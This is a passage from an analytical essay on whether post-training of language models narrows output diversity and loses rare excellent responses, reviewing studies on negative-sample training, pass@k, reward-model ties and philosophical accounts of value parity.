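Another approach is to penalise wrong outputs without rewarding correct ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each, and compared training on only the correct attempts, only the wrong ones, and both.

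Negative-only training made single attempts about as accurate as the standard methods did. The model's entropy on separate test problems stayed close to its starting level, whereas positive-only training reduced it quickly and the standard methods fell in between. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the negative-only model matched or outperformed the original.

On Qwen3-4B, the negative-only version scored 94.0% on a mathematics test without extended reasoning, compared with 93.9% for a standard method. Qwen3-4B already scored 94.5% in its separate reasoning mode, so the training may mostly have made an existing ability available outside that mode. Zhu and colleagues also think that negative training refines what a model already knows rather than adding new behaviour.

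The contrast between positive and negative training is puzzling, because in their equations the two have the same goal. Every response is either correct or wrong, so

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 1 - P(\text{correct})$$

and minimising one is the same as maximising the other. The difference must therefore come from working with a few sampled responses at a time. Suppose a model already solves a problem in two ways, each half the time. Negative-only training finds no mistakes and changes nothing. Positive-only training might see one solution five times and the other three, and reinforce the first more. The next batch is then likelier to favour it again, and after many rounds one solution may be all that remains.

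Negative-only training still sharpens the distribution a little as it suppresses bad outputs. Zhu and colleagues show that penalising a token raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Exact suppression, or conditioning, would raise all those scores equally. If the penalised token has a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.4 and 0.1, the 0.4 token gains four times as much in score as the 0.1 token, so it goes from being four times as probable to more than four times as probable.

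The stable entropy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers all outputs, including incorrect ones. The negative-only model still made more mistakes on its training problems than the other trained models, so some of the entropy may be variety among those mistakes. The strong results with many attempts are better evidence that useful variety survived, but a direct test would measure diversity among correct outputs alone.

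Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found negative-only training less dependable. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it only matched a standard method when each model had 32 attempts. It harmed a model that had already learned to reason from another model's answers. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward fluctuated without steady progress, and the model eventually produced garbled characters.

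Tang and colleagues explain that the penalties kept pushing probability away from likely tokens, and some of it went to irrelevant ones. A penalty on a whole response also applies to the parts that were fine. A solution with one wrong sum still contains mostly sensible words, and penalizing them all equally tends to push the model away from ordinary language.

Training on more informative mistakes might reduce this problem. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near-misses than from random wrong answers, and proposes using a separate model to produce plausible errors for training.

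Training only on correct attempts also had faults in Tang and colleagues' tests, where Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working through the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best when correct attempts had half the weight of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend training on both and giving more weight to the wrong attempts.

Cheng (2026) makes a much broader case for negative signals in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*. Cheng argues that people's positive preferences depend on context and can't be fully specified, whereas errors are discrete, finite and independently checkable. For example, whether a statement is false doesn't depend on the reader's taste. Each prohibition removes some responses without restoring any, so after enough prohibitions almost any remaining response should be acceptable.

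That describes conditioning well, and it works for a wrong date or a program that crashes. But the paper presents no new experiments, and it assumes that errors form a finite list, which isn't true of much of what people dislike. Dullness, for example, isn't a discrete error. Cheng accepts that negative rules may not work well for helpfulness, creativity and tone, which excludes many of the requests where variety matters most.

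A growing list of prohibitions doesn't protect variety either. A model that always replies "I don't know" could satisfy a very long list. Cheng relies on the remaining space becoming "narrow enough" for any response in it to be acceptable, but nothing guarantees that unusual good responses stay inside it. The paper's main evidence is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, though Cheng misidentifies its authors in the reference list. The paper also doesn't discuss the failures that Tang and colleagues found.

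### Discarding bad outputs one at a time

Conditioning needs no training if software can check each output. The software draws responses, discarding bad ones, until one passes. This is *rejection sampling*. With a perfect check, it produces exactly the conditioned distribution, so A, B, C and D appear in their original ratios.

Getting one accepted output takes $1/s$ draws on average, where $s$ is the share of outputs that pass. At the example's acceptance rate of 47%, that is about 2.1 draws. At 1%, it is 100, and about one request in twenty needs more than 298. Drawing two or three times is practical for many uses, but drawing 100 times usually is not, especially when the responses are long or someone is waiting.

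An imperfect check also works less well when good outputs are rare. Suppose it passes every good output and wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones. If 47% of all outputs are acceptable, about 1% of those that pass are bad, but if only 1% are acceptable, about half of those that pass are. A check that wrongly rejects unusual outputs also narrows the range of good ones, because their relative probabilities stay the same only if the check is equally likely to reject each of them.

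Choosing the highest-scoring of several draws also needs no training, but it sharpens the distribution. If a judge prefers A even slightly, picking the best of eight returns A 94% of the time. To remove bad outputs without sharpening the rest, the check should accept or reject outputs without ranking the ones it accepts.

Developers can instead filter during training, by fine-tuning a model on its own accepted outputs. Kruszewski and colleagues go further and explicitly train the model to match the conditioned distribution. A setting in their method moves the training objective between the forward divergence, which leads the model to cover more of the target, and the reverse divergence, which leads it to avoid errors more strictly.

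They tested it on Lean, software that checks formal mathematical proofs, with a 7-billion-parameter model that already knew the language. Settings near the forward end preserved rare proofs best and made single attempts considerably more reliable, though other settings were more accurate on single attempts. Standard reinforcement learning without a KL penalty was among the more accurate methods, but it left the model unable to solve many problems that the original model could occasionally solve in the same number of attempts. On one problem, the trained model produced 16 identical proofs.

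A strong KL penalty preserved most of the rare successes too. With a $\beta$ of 0.1 and right-or-wrong rewards, the tilted optimum is practically the same as conditioning, so the experiment matches the theory. Kruszewski and colleagues caution that their results come from one task and one starting model.

Developers can therefore, in principle, remove bad outputs without sharpening the distribution of good ones, and rejection sampling does this whenever the check is accurate and good outputs aren't too rare. Training can come close on formal proofs, where the check is exact and gives every valid proof the same score, but even there the settings that kept the most variety left more errors. For a story or an essay, developers usually have only a graded reward that ranks good responses against each other. Strongly optimising that reward removes bad responses but also sharpens the distribution.

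## Whether rare excellent outputs are lost along with the bad

Sharpening makes rare outputs rarer, including excellent ones. If a model's best work turns up once in 100 responses, losing it barely changes the average quality, so someone who reads a single response will hardly notice. The loss matters to people who generate many responses and keep the best.

### Average draws and best draws

If each draw has a probability $q$ of being excellent, the chance of getting at least one excellent output in $n$ independent draws is

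$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

A set of 100 draws contains at least one excellent output 63% of the time when $q$ is 1%, but less than 10% of the time when $q$ is 0.1%.

A model can therefore write better stories on average but have a worse best story out of 100. Suppose that 1% of a base model's stories score 10 out of 10, 29% score 5 and 70% score 1. A post-trained model writes a 10 only once in 1,000 attempts, but all its other stories score 7. The base model averages 2.25 and the post-trained model 7.0, so the post-trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one story. But the best of 100 stories averages about 8.2 for the base model and 7.3 for the post-trained one, and the base model's average best score is higher for any sample of 57 or more stories.

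If post-training had instead raised $q$ from 1% to 3%, a set of 100 would contain an excellent story 95% of the time, and the post-trained model would be ahead for any number of draws. Perfect quality control would also raise $q$, so a fall in $q$ is evidence against premise 3, no matter how much the average improves.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Problems with checkable answers let researchers measure $q$. If a model solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts, a correct solution is a rare excellent output. Researchers report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, averaged over a set of problems.

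Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters against versions trained directly from them with reinforcement learning. Both received the same prompts, without worked examples, and used the same sampling settings.

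The reinforcement-trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, the trained model could solve almost no problems that its base model couldn't.

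Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. This helped slightly but didn't close the gap, so a user can't recover all the lost solutions by adjusting the sampling.

These results are about reinforcement learning alone. In the same study, a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, scored well above its base model throughout. This is the case where training raises $q$. The coding and image experiments showed the same crossover as the mathematics ones, but their starting models had already had some post-training.

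### Why training misses rare solutions

Training is likely to lose rare excellent outputs because it rewards only the solutions it happens to sample, a tendency called selection bias. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) calculates how often GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, would miss a rare solution. GRPO samples a group of attempts at a problem, often eight, and rewards those that score above the group's average. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92.3% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt, and if it solves the problem 10% of the time, 43% contain none.

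A group in which every attempt fails provides almost no training signal for GRPO, because no attempt is better than the rest. This doesn't directly make a rare solution less likely, but training on easier problems changes the same parameters and can lower that solution's probability before any group includes it. Zhou therefore expects losses mainly on problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts.

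Zhou's remedy first gives the base model eight attempts at each problem. If all eight fail, training keeps the new model close to the base model on that problem instead of optimizing for reward. Across three training runs, this did better than ordinary GRPO with both single attempts and large numbers of attempts.

### Gains hidden inside the loss

A fall in pass@256 is a net change, so a model may learn to solve some problems during training while losing the ability to solve a larger number. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems through the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, mostly early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model could solve.

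Much of the damage came late in training, when accuracy barely improved. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is practically certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can only narrow the model's outputs. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, puts most weight on problems where every attempt failed and skips those the model already solves often. The table compares this method with the base model and with a plain form of reinforcement learning.

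| Benchmark | Base, 1 attempt | Gating, 1 attempt | Base, 256 attempts | Plain method, 256 attempts | Gating, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The gated model was more accurate on single attempts and lost no accuracy at 256 attempts. The 10-point gain on AIME is only three problems out of 30, but the gated method also avoided the plain method's losses on the other, larger benchmarks. Training can therefore improve average answers without losing rare solutions, at least for a 7B model on mathematics.

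But the two remedies conflict. Where every attempt fails, Zhou stops pursuing reward, while Chen and colleagues train hardest, by penalising those attempts. Both report better results than standard training, so it remains unclear which updates cause the damage.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, makes the much stronger claim that every gain on single attempts comes with a loss over repeated attempts. The proof assumes a model chooses among fixed strategies, each of which is the only way to solve some problems. Suppose algebra solves 80% of problems, drawing a diagram solves the other 20%, and a model uses algebra on 70% of attempts and diagrams on the rest. It solves 62% of problems on one attempt and 99% within ten. If training raises the use of algebra to 99%, the model solves 79% on one attempt but only 82% within ten.

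The conclusion depends on those assumptions. Liu shows that if one strategy is good at everything, a model can switch to it without losing the ability to solve any problem. The mathematics also treats each strategy's success rate as fixed, so it leaves out training that makes a model better at algebra. In Chen and colleagues' results on MATH-500, the gated model beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested, which suggests that real training isn't always so constrained.

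*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of this dispute, concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model can already do but may produce new abilities near the limit of its competence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) focuses training near that limit. A teacher gives guidance on a few problems that the model narrowly fails to solve, so that some attempts succeed and can be rewarded. This raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning.

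### Lucky hits and limited attempts

With enough attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of finding the right one at least once in 256 tries and a 64% chance in 1,024. Extra attempts don't help a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer. The base model's scattered mistakes may therefore raise its pass@k even when its reasoning is unsound.

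Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind them on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the base model had one for five of the six clear cases, and the trained model for four of six. Luck therefore explains little of the base model's coverage on GSM8K, but the AIME sample is too small to show whether the same is true for hard problems. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in coding results, since they rarely pass a full set of tests.

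Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If $q$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.2%, all 256 attempts fail about 60% of the time. Some of the problems that Chen and colleagues found had become solvable or unsolvable may have changed status by chance. The overall fall in pass@256 is harder to explain by chance, which should move problems in both directions.

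Which model looks better also depends on $k$. On MATH-500, Chen and colleagues' GRPO model was ahead of the base model at four attempts but behind at eight. Many of Yue and colleagues' crossovers came much later, and a curve that stops at 256 attempts can't rule out a crossover at 1,000. Yue and colleagues also point out that, with enough attempts, even typing random words would produce a correct solution. A crossover at eight attempts affects ordinary use, while one at 1,000 matters only to someone with a large computing budget and an automatic checker.

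### Correct answers that pass@k treats alike

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the total probability of a correct answer. A model that can produce twenty different proofs scores the same as a model that can produce only one, if both succeed equally often. If training shifted all of an elegant proof's probability to a clumsy but correct one, pass@k would not change.

*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a post-trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K problems, GRPO and fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solutions. With 32 attempts, both models solved about 97% of the test problems. But the correct solutions were less varied after GRPO, with a share of distinct three-word sequences of 0.44, compared with 0.51 after fine-tuning. The gap remained when the researchers cut all the solutions to the same length.

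This measures wording, and the correct solutions may still have used the same few methods. The model is also small, and the experiment didn't include a true base model. But the experiment shows that an unchanged pass@k doesn't prove that the variety of good solutions survived.

On the harder problems in MATH-500, neither GRPO nor fine-tuning improved on the starting model's single-attempt accuracy. GRPO scored higher than fine-tuning because it lost less of that accuracy.

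### Putting the base model back

Stories have no answer key, so a direct test would draw 100 from each model, ask people to choose the best in each set, and compare the two winners. Average win rates can't replace this test. For example, the finished Olmo 3 models' win rate of over 97% for stories could mean that every base-model story has a slim chance of winning a vote, or that about 3% of them are better than nearly anything the finished models write. In the second case, a set of 100 base-model stories would contain at least one such story about 95% of the time.

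Methods that combine the base model with the post-trained model offer an indirect test. If they add variety without lowering quality, post-training must have made some good outputs rare.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* switches between a base model and a post-trained model while generating text. In the version that worked best, the base model chooses the next word when its top candidate has a probability below a set threshold. The post-trained model writes the rest, including all punctuation and formatting. This is the reverse of nudging, and it is based on the idea that several continuations would often be good where the base model is unsure.

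Four expert annotators compared the combination based on Llama 3 8B with the post-trained model alone. On NoveltyBench, which consists of open-ended requests, they rated the combination's quality 4.04 out of 5 and the post-trained model's 2.83. They judged the combination's outputs more varied in 79.0% of cases and more creative in 79.6%. On WildChat, which consists of real conversations, the quality ratings were 3.83 and 3.44, and the annotators judged the combination more creative in 61.8% of cases. Combining two post-trained models under the same rule brought almost no benefit, so the gain seems to depend on including the base model.

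The human comparison may make the method look better than it is. The researchers matched the two systems on an automatic quality score (5.93 for the post-trained model and 5.85 for the combination), but the post-trained Llama 3 8B scored 7.62 in an earlier test in the same paper. If they got the 5.93 by sampling at an unusually high temperature, the annotators were comparing the combination with a weakened version of the post-trained model.

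In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) combined the lower layers of a post-trained model, which process text first, with the upper layers of its base model. With Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the merged models' outputs varied more in meaning than the post-trained model's at almost every split point. In most settings, merging also balanced variety and quality better than changing the temperature did.

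However, they measured quality only for translation and summarising, where people usually want an accurate answer rather than an unusual one. For stories, they measured only variety, so some of the added variety may be bad text. They also ran the post-trained models without chat templates, which probably explains why the post-trained Qwen scored below its base model on quality. Beating the post-trained Qwen is therefore weak evidence that merging recovers anything good.

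Base-aligned collaboration gives the better evidence that post-training makes some good choices rare. But a combined output can join a base model's idea to a post-trained model's prose, and neither model might have written it alone. The ratings are also averages, so they make it more plausible that the base model can produce good options that the post-trained model seldom does, but they don't show that the base model's best outputs were better than the post-trained model's.

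### Finding the excellent output

Pass@k assumes there is a way to recognise a correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones. Yue and colleagues chose pass@k because they wanted to know what a model could do, not how useful it was in practice. Tests can check whether code is correct, but judging an essay requires a reader or a model, and both make mistakes.

Suppose a judge accepts every excellent output and 5% of the rest. That sounds accurate, but if 1% of outputs are excellent, then out of 10,000 it accepts 100 excellent ones and 495 others. The share of accepted outputs that are excellent is

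$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.17$$

The judge is right only 17% of the time when it accepts something.

Such mistakes can reverse the result of the story example, in which the base model did better over 100 draws. If the judge's wrong acceptances are random and a user takes one accepted story from the base model, she gets a 10 about one time in six. Otherwise she probably gets a bad story, and her average is about 3.5. With the post-trained model, only 2% of accepted stories are excellent, but the wrongly accepted ones all score 7, so she averages about 7.1.

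Defenders of alignment training have a point that an excellent output is of little use if nobody finds it. Most people are better served by an assistant whose writing is reliably 7 out of 10 than by a model that produces one excellent piece among a hundred failures.

But some people do search, and an imperfect judge can still help them. Out of 100 base-model stories, the judge in this example accepts about six. A writer who reads those six will find an excellent story whenever the set of 100 contains one, which is 63% of the time, without reading the other 94. Letting the judge make the final choice does not work. Searching also suits an editor who wants one good title from fifty, or a poet who wants a single usable line, because reading a title takes seconds and the bad ones do no harm.

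Researchers search on a larger scale. Yue and colleagues went through 2,048 samples from a base model to find correct reasoning for the hardest AIME problems. Even with an automatic checker, if $q$ falls from 1% to 0.1%, each success takes ten times as many draws on average. Searchers can avoid the extra draws by using the base model directly when developers publish both it and the assistant, as those of Qwen and Llama have. If a company offers only the assistant, its users can search only what post-training left.

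## What "best response" means when a request has many good answers

The story examples so far gave each story a single score, as if all readers agreed on it. Premise 4, that concentrating on a best response loses nothing, similarly assumes that a best response exists. The premise is hard to dispute for requests that have one, so the disagreement is over how many do and what an assistant should do with the rest.

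Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give a rough idea of how many requests have many good answers. They had GPT-4o sort short English requests that people had sent to a chatbot. It classified 26,070 as allowing several valid responses and 8,817 as not, so about three quarters were open-ended. That probably overstates how often premise 4 fails, because the open-ended group includes requests to explain a concept, where one clear explanation may satisfy nearly everyone.

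### Five kinds of request

Whether concentration does any harm depends on how the good answers to a request relate to each other.

| The good answers | Example request | What is lost if the model always gives the same one |
|---|---|---|
| Only one is correct | What is 17 × 24? | Nothing, if the model gives the correct one |
| Several are equally good | Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019 | Nothing, for someone who needs one name |
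| They are good in ways that no single scale can rank | Suggest something to do on Sunday | Whatever the other answers did better |
| Their worth depends on the reader | Write me a short story | Stories that readers with other tastes would have preferred |
| Their worth depends on what else is on offer | Give us another idea for the school fundraiser | Nearly everything after the first idea |

Premise 4 can also cover the Wimbledon question, even though it has no single best answer. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six correct names, and Simona Halep is as good an answer as Novak Djokovic. Only someone who collects many answers would mind always getting Djokovic, such as a quiz writer who wants a different champion each week.

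The fundraiser is at the other extreme. Suppose a school can hold two events, and that a cake stall would raise £800 by itself, a biscuit stall £700 and a quiz night £600. The two stalls would sell to the same parents, so together they would raise only £900, while the cake stall and the quiz would raise £1,400. If $V(S)$ is the value of a set of ideas $S$, then adding idea $y$ is worth

$$v(y \mid S) = V(S \cup \{y\}) - V(S)$$

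Once the school has a cake stall, the biscuit stall adds £100 and the quiz adds £600. The best pair therefore includes the quiz, even though it scores lowest of the three when each idea is judged alone. The same problem can arise between users who never meet. For example, a good bakery name becomes a poor one if the assistant has already given it to the bakery across the road.

### Answers that no single scale can rank

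Choosing between two good answers can be hard even for one person who knows exactly what she wants. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang gives the example of choosing between an afternoon at the museum and a hike in the woods. Each is better in some respects, and there may be nothing more to say about which is better overall.

Chang argues that two options can be unequal even when neither is better than the other. *Parity of Value* (2007), a post on a philosophy blog, sets out the argument in steps. In the example, Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo in creative genius. Mozart+, an imagined composer slightly more creative than Mozart, is better than Mozart but still not better than Michelangelo. If Mozart and Michelangelo were equal, any improvement to Mozart would put him ahead, so the two are not equal.

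The argument also works for Sunday outings. Suppose the museum starts offering free coffee. That improves the museum trip, but it needn't settle the choice between the museum and the hike. A reward model can't represent this, because it gives each response one number $r$, and numbers obey the rule

$$r(\text{museum}) = r(\text{hike}) \;\text{ and }\; r(\text{museum with coffee}) > r(\text{museum}) \;\Rightarrow\; r(\text{museum with coffee}) > r(\text{hike})$$

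Any scores the model gives will rank the hike above, below or level with each of the two museum trips. As with the 55–45 vote in the earlier example, training may then make the higher-scoring option nearly certain, even if its lead is worth only a cup of coffee.

Chang calls the relation between such options *parity*. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang's reply to critics, describes it as a fourth relation alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good". Some philosophers think instead that one option really is better and we don't know which, and others think that "more creative" is too vague to settle the question. If the problem is only ignorance, every such request has a best response and premise 4 applies to it. That doesn't help a developer much, though, since nobody can say which response to concentrate on. On the other two accounts, there may be no best response.

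It is less clear what anyone loses. A person with one free Sunday who goes to the museum hasn't made a mistake, even if she would never have heard about the hike. But the loss builds up if an assistant suggests the museum every time she asks. Its suggestions never lead her to the fresh air and exercise of a hike, and a better museum doesn't make up for that.

### Three readers and three stories

Readers can also simply want different things. Suppose Ann, Bill and Cara score three stories out of 10.

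| | Ann | Bill | Cara | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story X | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Story Y | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Story Z | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |

Story X has the highest average score, so a model that maximises the average always writes X, and everyone gets a 7. If the model instead offers both Y and Z, which have lower averages, and lets people choose, Ann takes Y, Cara takes Z, Bill takes either, and everyone gets a 10.

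The gain depends on readers having a choice. If the model picks Y or Z at random and each reader sees only that story, the average is 6.7, worse than X, and Ann and Cara each have an even chance of getting a story they hate. If the model draws twice at random and each reader picks their favourite of the two, the average is 8.3, but Ann still has a one in four chance of getting Z twice. An assistant that gives a single answer to a stranger therefore has a good reason to write X.

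The example also shows that "best" can depend on the counting rule, even when everyone's scores are known. Developers usually collect votes between pairs of responses, not averages. Ann and Bill prefer Y to X, and Bill and Cara prefer Z to X, so X loses both votes by two to one. A developer who followed the votes would therefore train the model to avoid X, even though X has the best average score. If that model then settled on Y, perhaps because slightly more raters shared Ann's taste, Cara would get a response she scores 0 every time.

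### How much real readers disagree

Most preference datasets have only a few ratings per response, which is too few to tell a story like X from a story like Y. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 per response. They took 50 open-ended requests, grouped many models' responses to each one into 15 clusters, and drew one response from each cluster to get a varied set. People rated each response from 1 to 5. People also compared ten pairs of responses per request, using five options that ranged from "much better" to "much worse" and included "similar". In total, 2,296 people provided 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. Their first language was English and, judging by their nationalities, most lived in the United States, Britain or Canada.

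The raters often disagreed. Jiang and colleagues measured the entropy of the 25 votes on each pair, and the values clustered towards the high end. On some pairs, the raters split almost evenly across all five options.

That could mean that readers have different tastes, or that they found the choice hard and answered almost at random. The difference matters for premise 4, because if Ann dislikes Z today but would like it tomorrow, there is no point in keeping Y for her. The study can't distinguish the two explanations because it didn't ask the same people to judge the same responses again. Random answers are plausible, since people in the three-day test described earlier were very inconsistent when they saw only a slight difference. But *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) provides some evidence for real differences in taste. It examined other datasets with repeated ratings and found that the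 scores often formed separate, opposed groups, while random answers would more naturally produce one broad group.

### Whether scoring models notice

Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human rating with scores from six reward models and four set-ups that used language models as judges. The table shows the correlations, where 1 would mean that a model ranked the responses exactly as people did on average. The ranges cover different ways of choosing the subsets.

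| Responses | Reward models | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| The 40% closest in quality, chosen within each request | 0.28–0.33 | 0.21–0.24 |
| The 40% closest in quality, chosen across all requests | 0.10–0.16 | 0.09–0.12 |
| The 60 that raters disagreed about most | 0.08–0.32 | 0.12–0.33 |

They conclude that models match people less well when responses are similar in quality or when people disagree. The result in the first row is the best supported. Even on the full set, agreement is weak and varies a lot between reward models, from 0.08 for one of Nvidia's to 0.46 for one from the Allen Institute.

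The drops in the other rows are harder to interpret. If responses are nearly equal in quality, most of the difference in their average ratings comes from which 25 people happened to rate them, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate poorly with those averages. Disputed responses have a similar problem, since a response that gets every score from 1 to 5 will average close to 3. Also, in training, a reward model mostly compares responses to the same request, and on that comparison the reward models did about as well as on the full set by some methods and only slightly worse by others.

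So the study gives good evidence that these models predict poorly what people like on average, but weaker evidence that disagreement makes them worse. It also doesn't test whether a model can predict *which* responses people will disagree about. An ordinary reward model can't express that prediction because it gives each response a single score, and a 6.7 could describe story Y or a story everyone finds fairly good.

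*Diffusion Reward Models* tries to fix this with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores. The predicted distributions were more likely to have several peaks when people disagreed more. For correctness ratings, the share with several peaks rose from 37.6% to 54.7% to 62.0% as disagreement grew. Disagreement is therefore partly predictable, but the model predicted several peaks in over a third of the least disputed cases, so it would be an unreliable guide to whether people disagree about any one story.

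### A threshold instead of a maximum

Defenders of quality control can argue that even a request without a best answer has bad ones, which post-training should remove. This replaces the maximum in premise 4 with a threshold, so the argument no longer requires every request to have a best response.

Chang's argument is consistent with this. Her examples include Talentlessi, a very bad composer who is worse than both Mozart and Michelangelo. Two options can be on a par while both are better than a third.

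Hardly anyone consistently treats all reactions to a work as equally right, as the Scottish philosopher David Hume points out in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), reprinted in Lander University's *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*. Hume describes the sceptical view that "a thousand different sentiments, excited by the same object, are all right", a line quoted in Liberty Fund's *David Hume on the Perception of Beauty*. On that view, nobody could call a story bad. But he says we would stop trusting the judgment of anyone who claimed that John Ogilby, a minor poet and translator, was as great as John Milton. According to Literariness' *Literary Criticism of David Hume* (2017), Hume based such verdicts on experience, not on rules worked out in advance.

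Hume also allowed that readers can harmlessly differ over which good writers they prefer. In the essay (full text on Hume Texts Online), he suggests that a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. This is close to the threshold view, which would reject Ogilby and accept the other three.

Hume's second example shows the risk of setting the threshold in the wrong place. He thought Joseph Addison was as far above John Bunyan as Milton was above Ogilby, but many readers today would put Bunyan first. A filter based on educated taste in 1757 might have removed *The Pilgrim's Progress*.

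Some standards don't depend on taste. One request in Jiang and colleagues' study asked for an advertisement for mobile car cleaning, in two sentences of no more than 30 characters each. There is no best advertisement, but both responses in the sample pair they print contain sentences that are too long. Software could have rejected both by counting characters, regardless of which was catchier.

The threshold is a strong defence, but it supports less than premise 4 did, because it justifies suppression but not sharpening. With a minimum average of 6, X, Y and Z all pass, so a developer has no grounds for training the model to write only X. If the developer raises the minimum to 6.8, only X passes, and the threshold again selects only the response with the highest average.

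### Reward models that can't leave a tie alone

Using a threshold in training requires a scoring model that separates good answers from bad ones and then treats the good ones alike. Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on questions with several right answers. The models were good at the first part, scoring the right answer clearly higher in 93–99% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. But for two answers of equal merit, both right or both wrong, they gave roughly equal scores only 35–45% of the time. ("Roughly equal" meant within 10% of the spread of scores for that question.)

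For the Wimbledon question, the reward model Skywork V1 gave Djokovic a score of −1.3. It gave −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, a wrong answer. Djokovic's fame presumably raised his score. Training on these scores would teach a model to name Djokovic and would slightly favor Sock over Farah.

Viswanathan and colleagues propose grouping responses and giving everything in a group the same reward. They score each response four times with small random parts of the reward model switched off, to estimate how uncertain the score is, and then group responses whose scores are probably close. This made all four reward models better at recognising ties but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Skywork V1 gave roughly equal scores to equally good answers in 52.5% of pairs, up from 42.4%, while its accuracy at telling right from wrong fell from 99.2%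 to 97.4%. For GRM, the first figure rose from 41.4% to 78.5% and the second fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. A cruder threshold, which passed the top half of the responses and failed the rest, ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only about two thirds of pairs.

They also built a reward model that mostly rewarded following instructions but slightly favored words like "possibly". When they trained a language model on its raw scores, the answer to one riddle changed from a sensible guess of "a casino" to text with "possibly" in almost every clause. A small preference between equally good answers was enough to cause this. With grouped rewards, the answer stayed readable. But they measured how well the trained models did their tasks, not how varied their good answers were, so it is reasonable to expect that grouped rewards help diversity, but they did not show it.

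### One response that lists several options

The second defence is aggregation, where one response combines several answers. Lake and colleagues described this for questions of fact and opinion. If every user gets the same list of ten good ideas, each user still has ten to choose from.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most responses gave one metaphor, and 85% of those compared time to a river. But 132 of the 750 responses offered a choice of several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons in the whole collection appeared only in those lists.

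That is good evidence for the defence, because the models could produce other metaphors and did so when they gave lists. However, most of the lists came from five of the 15 models. Users of the other ten would usually have to ask for a list, which requires knowing that the first answer was one of many.

A list of answers works well when each takes only a line or two. For the three readers, the model could describe Y and Z in a sentence each and write whichever one the reader picks. Ann might be able to tell from these descriptions that she'd prefer Y if Z is a horror story and she hates horror, but not if she would love Y for the way it is written.

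A list also fails to solve the bakeries' problem. If both owners get the same ten names with the best one at the top, they may well choose the same name.

### Asking for another

The last and simplest defence of narrow outputs is that a user who doesn't like an answer can ask for a different one, so a narrow first answer delays her by a few seconds.

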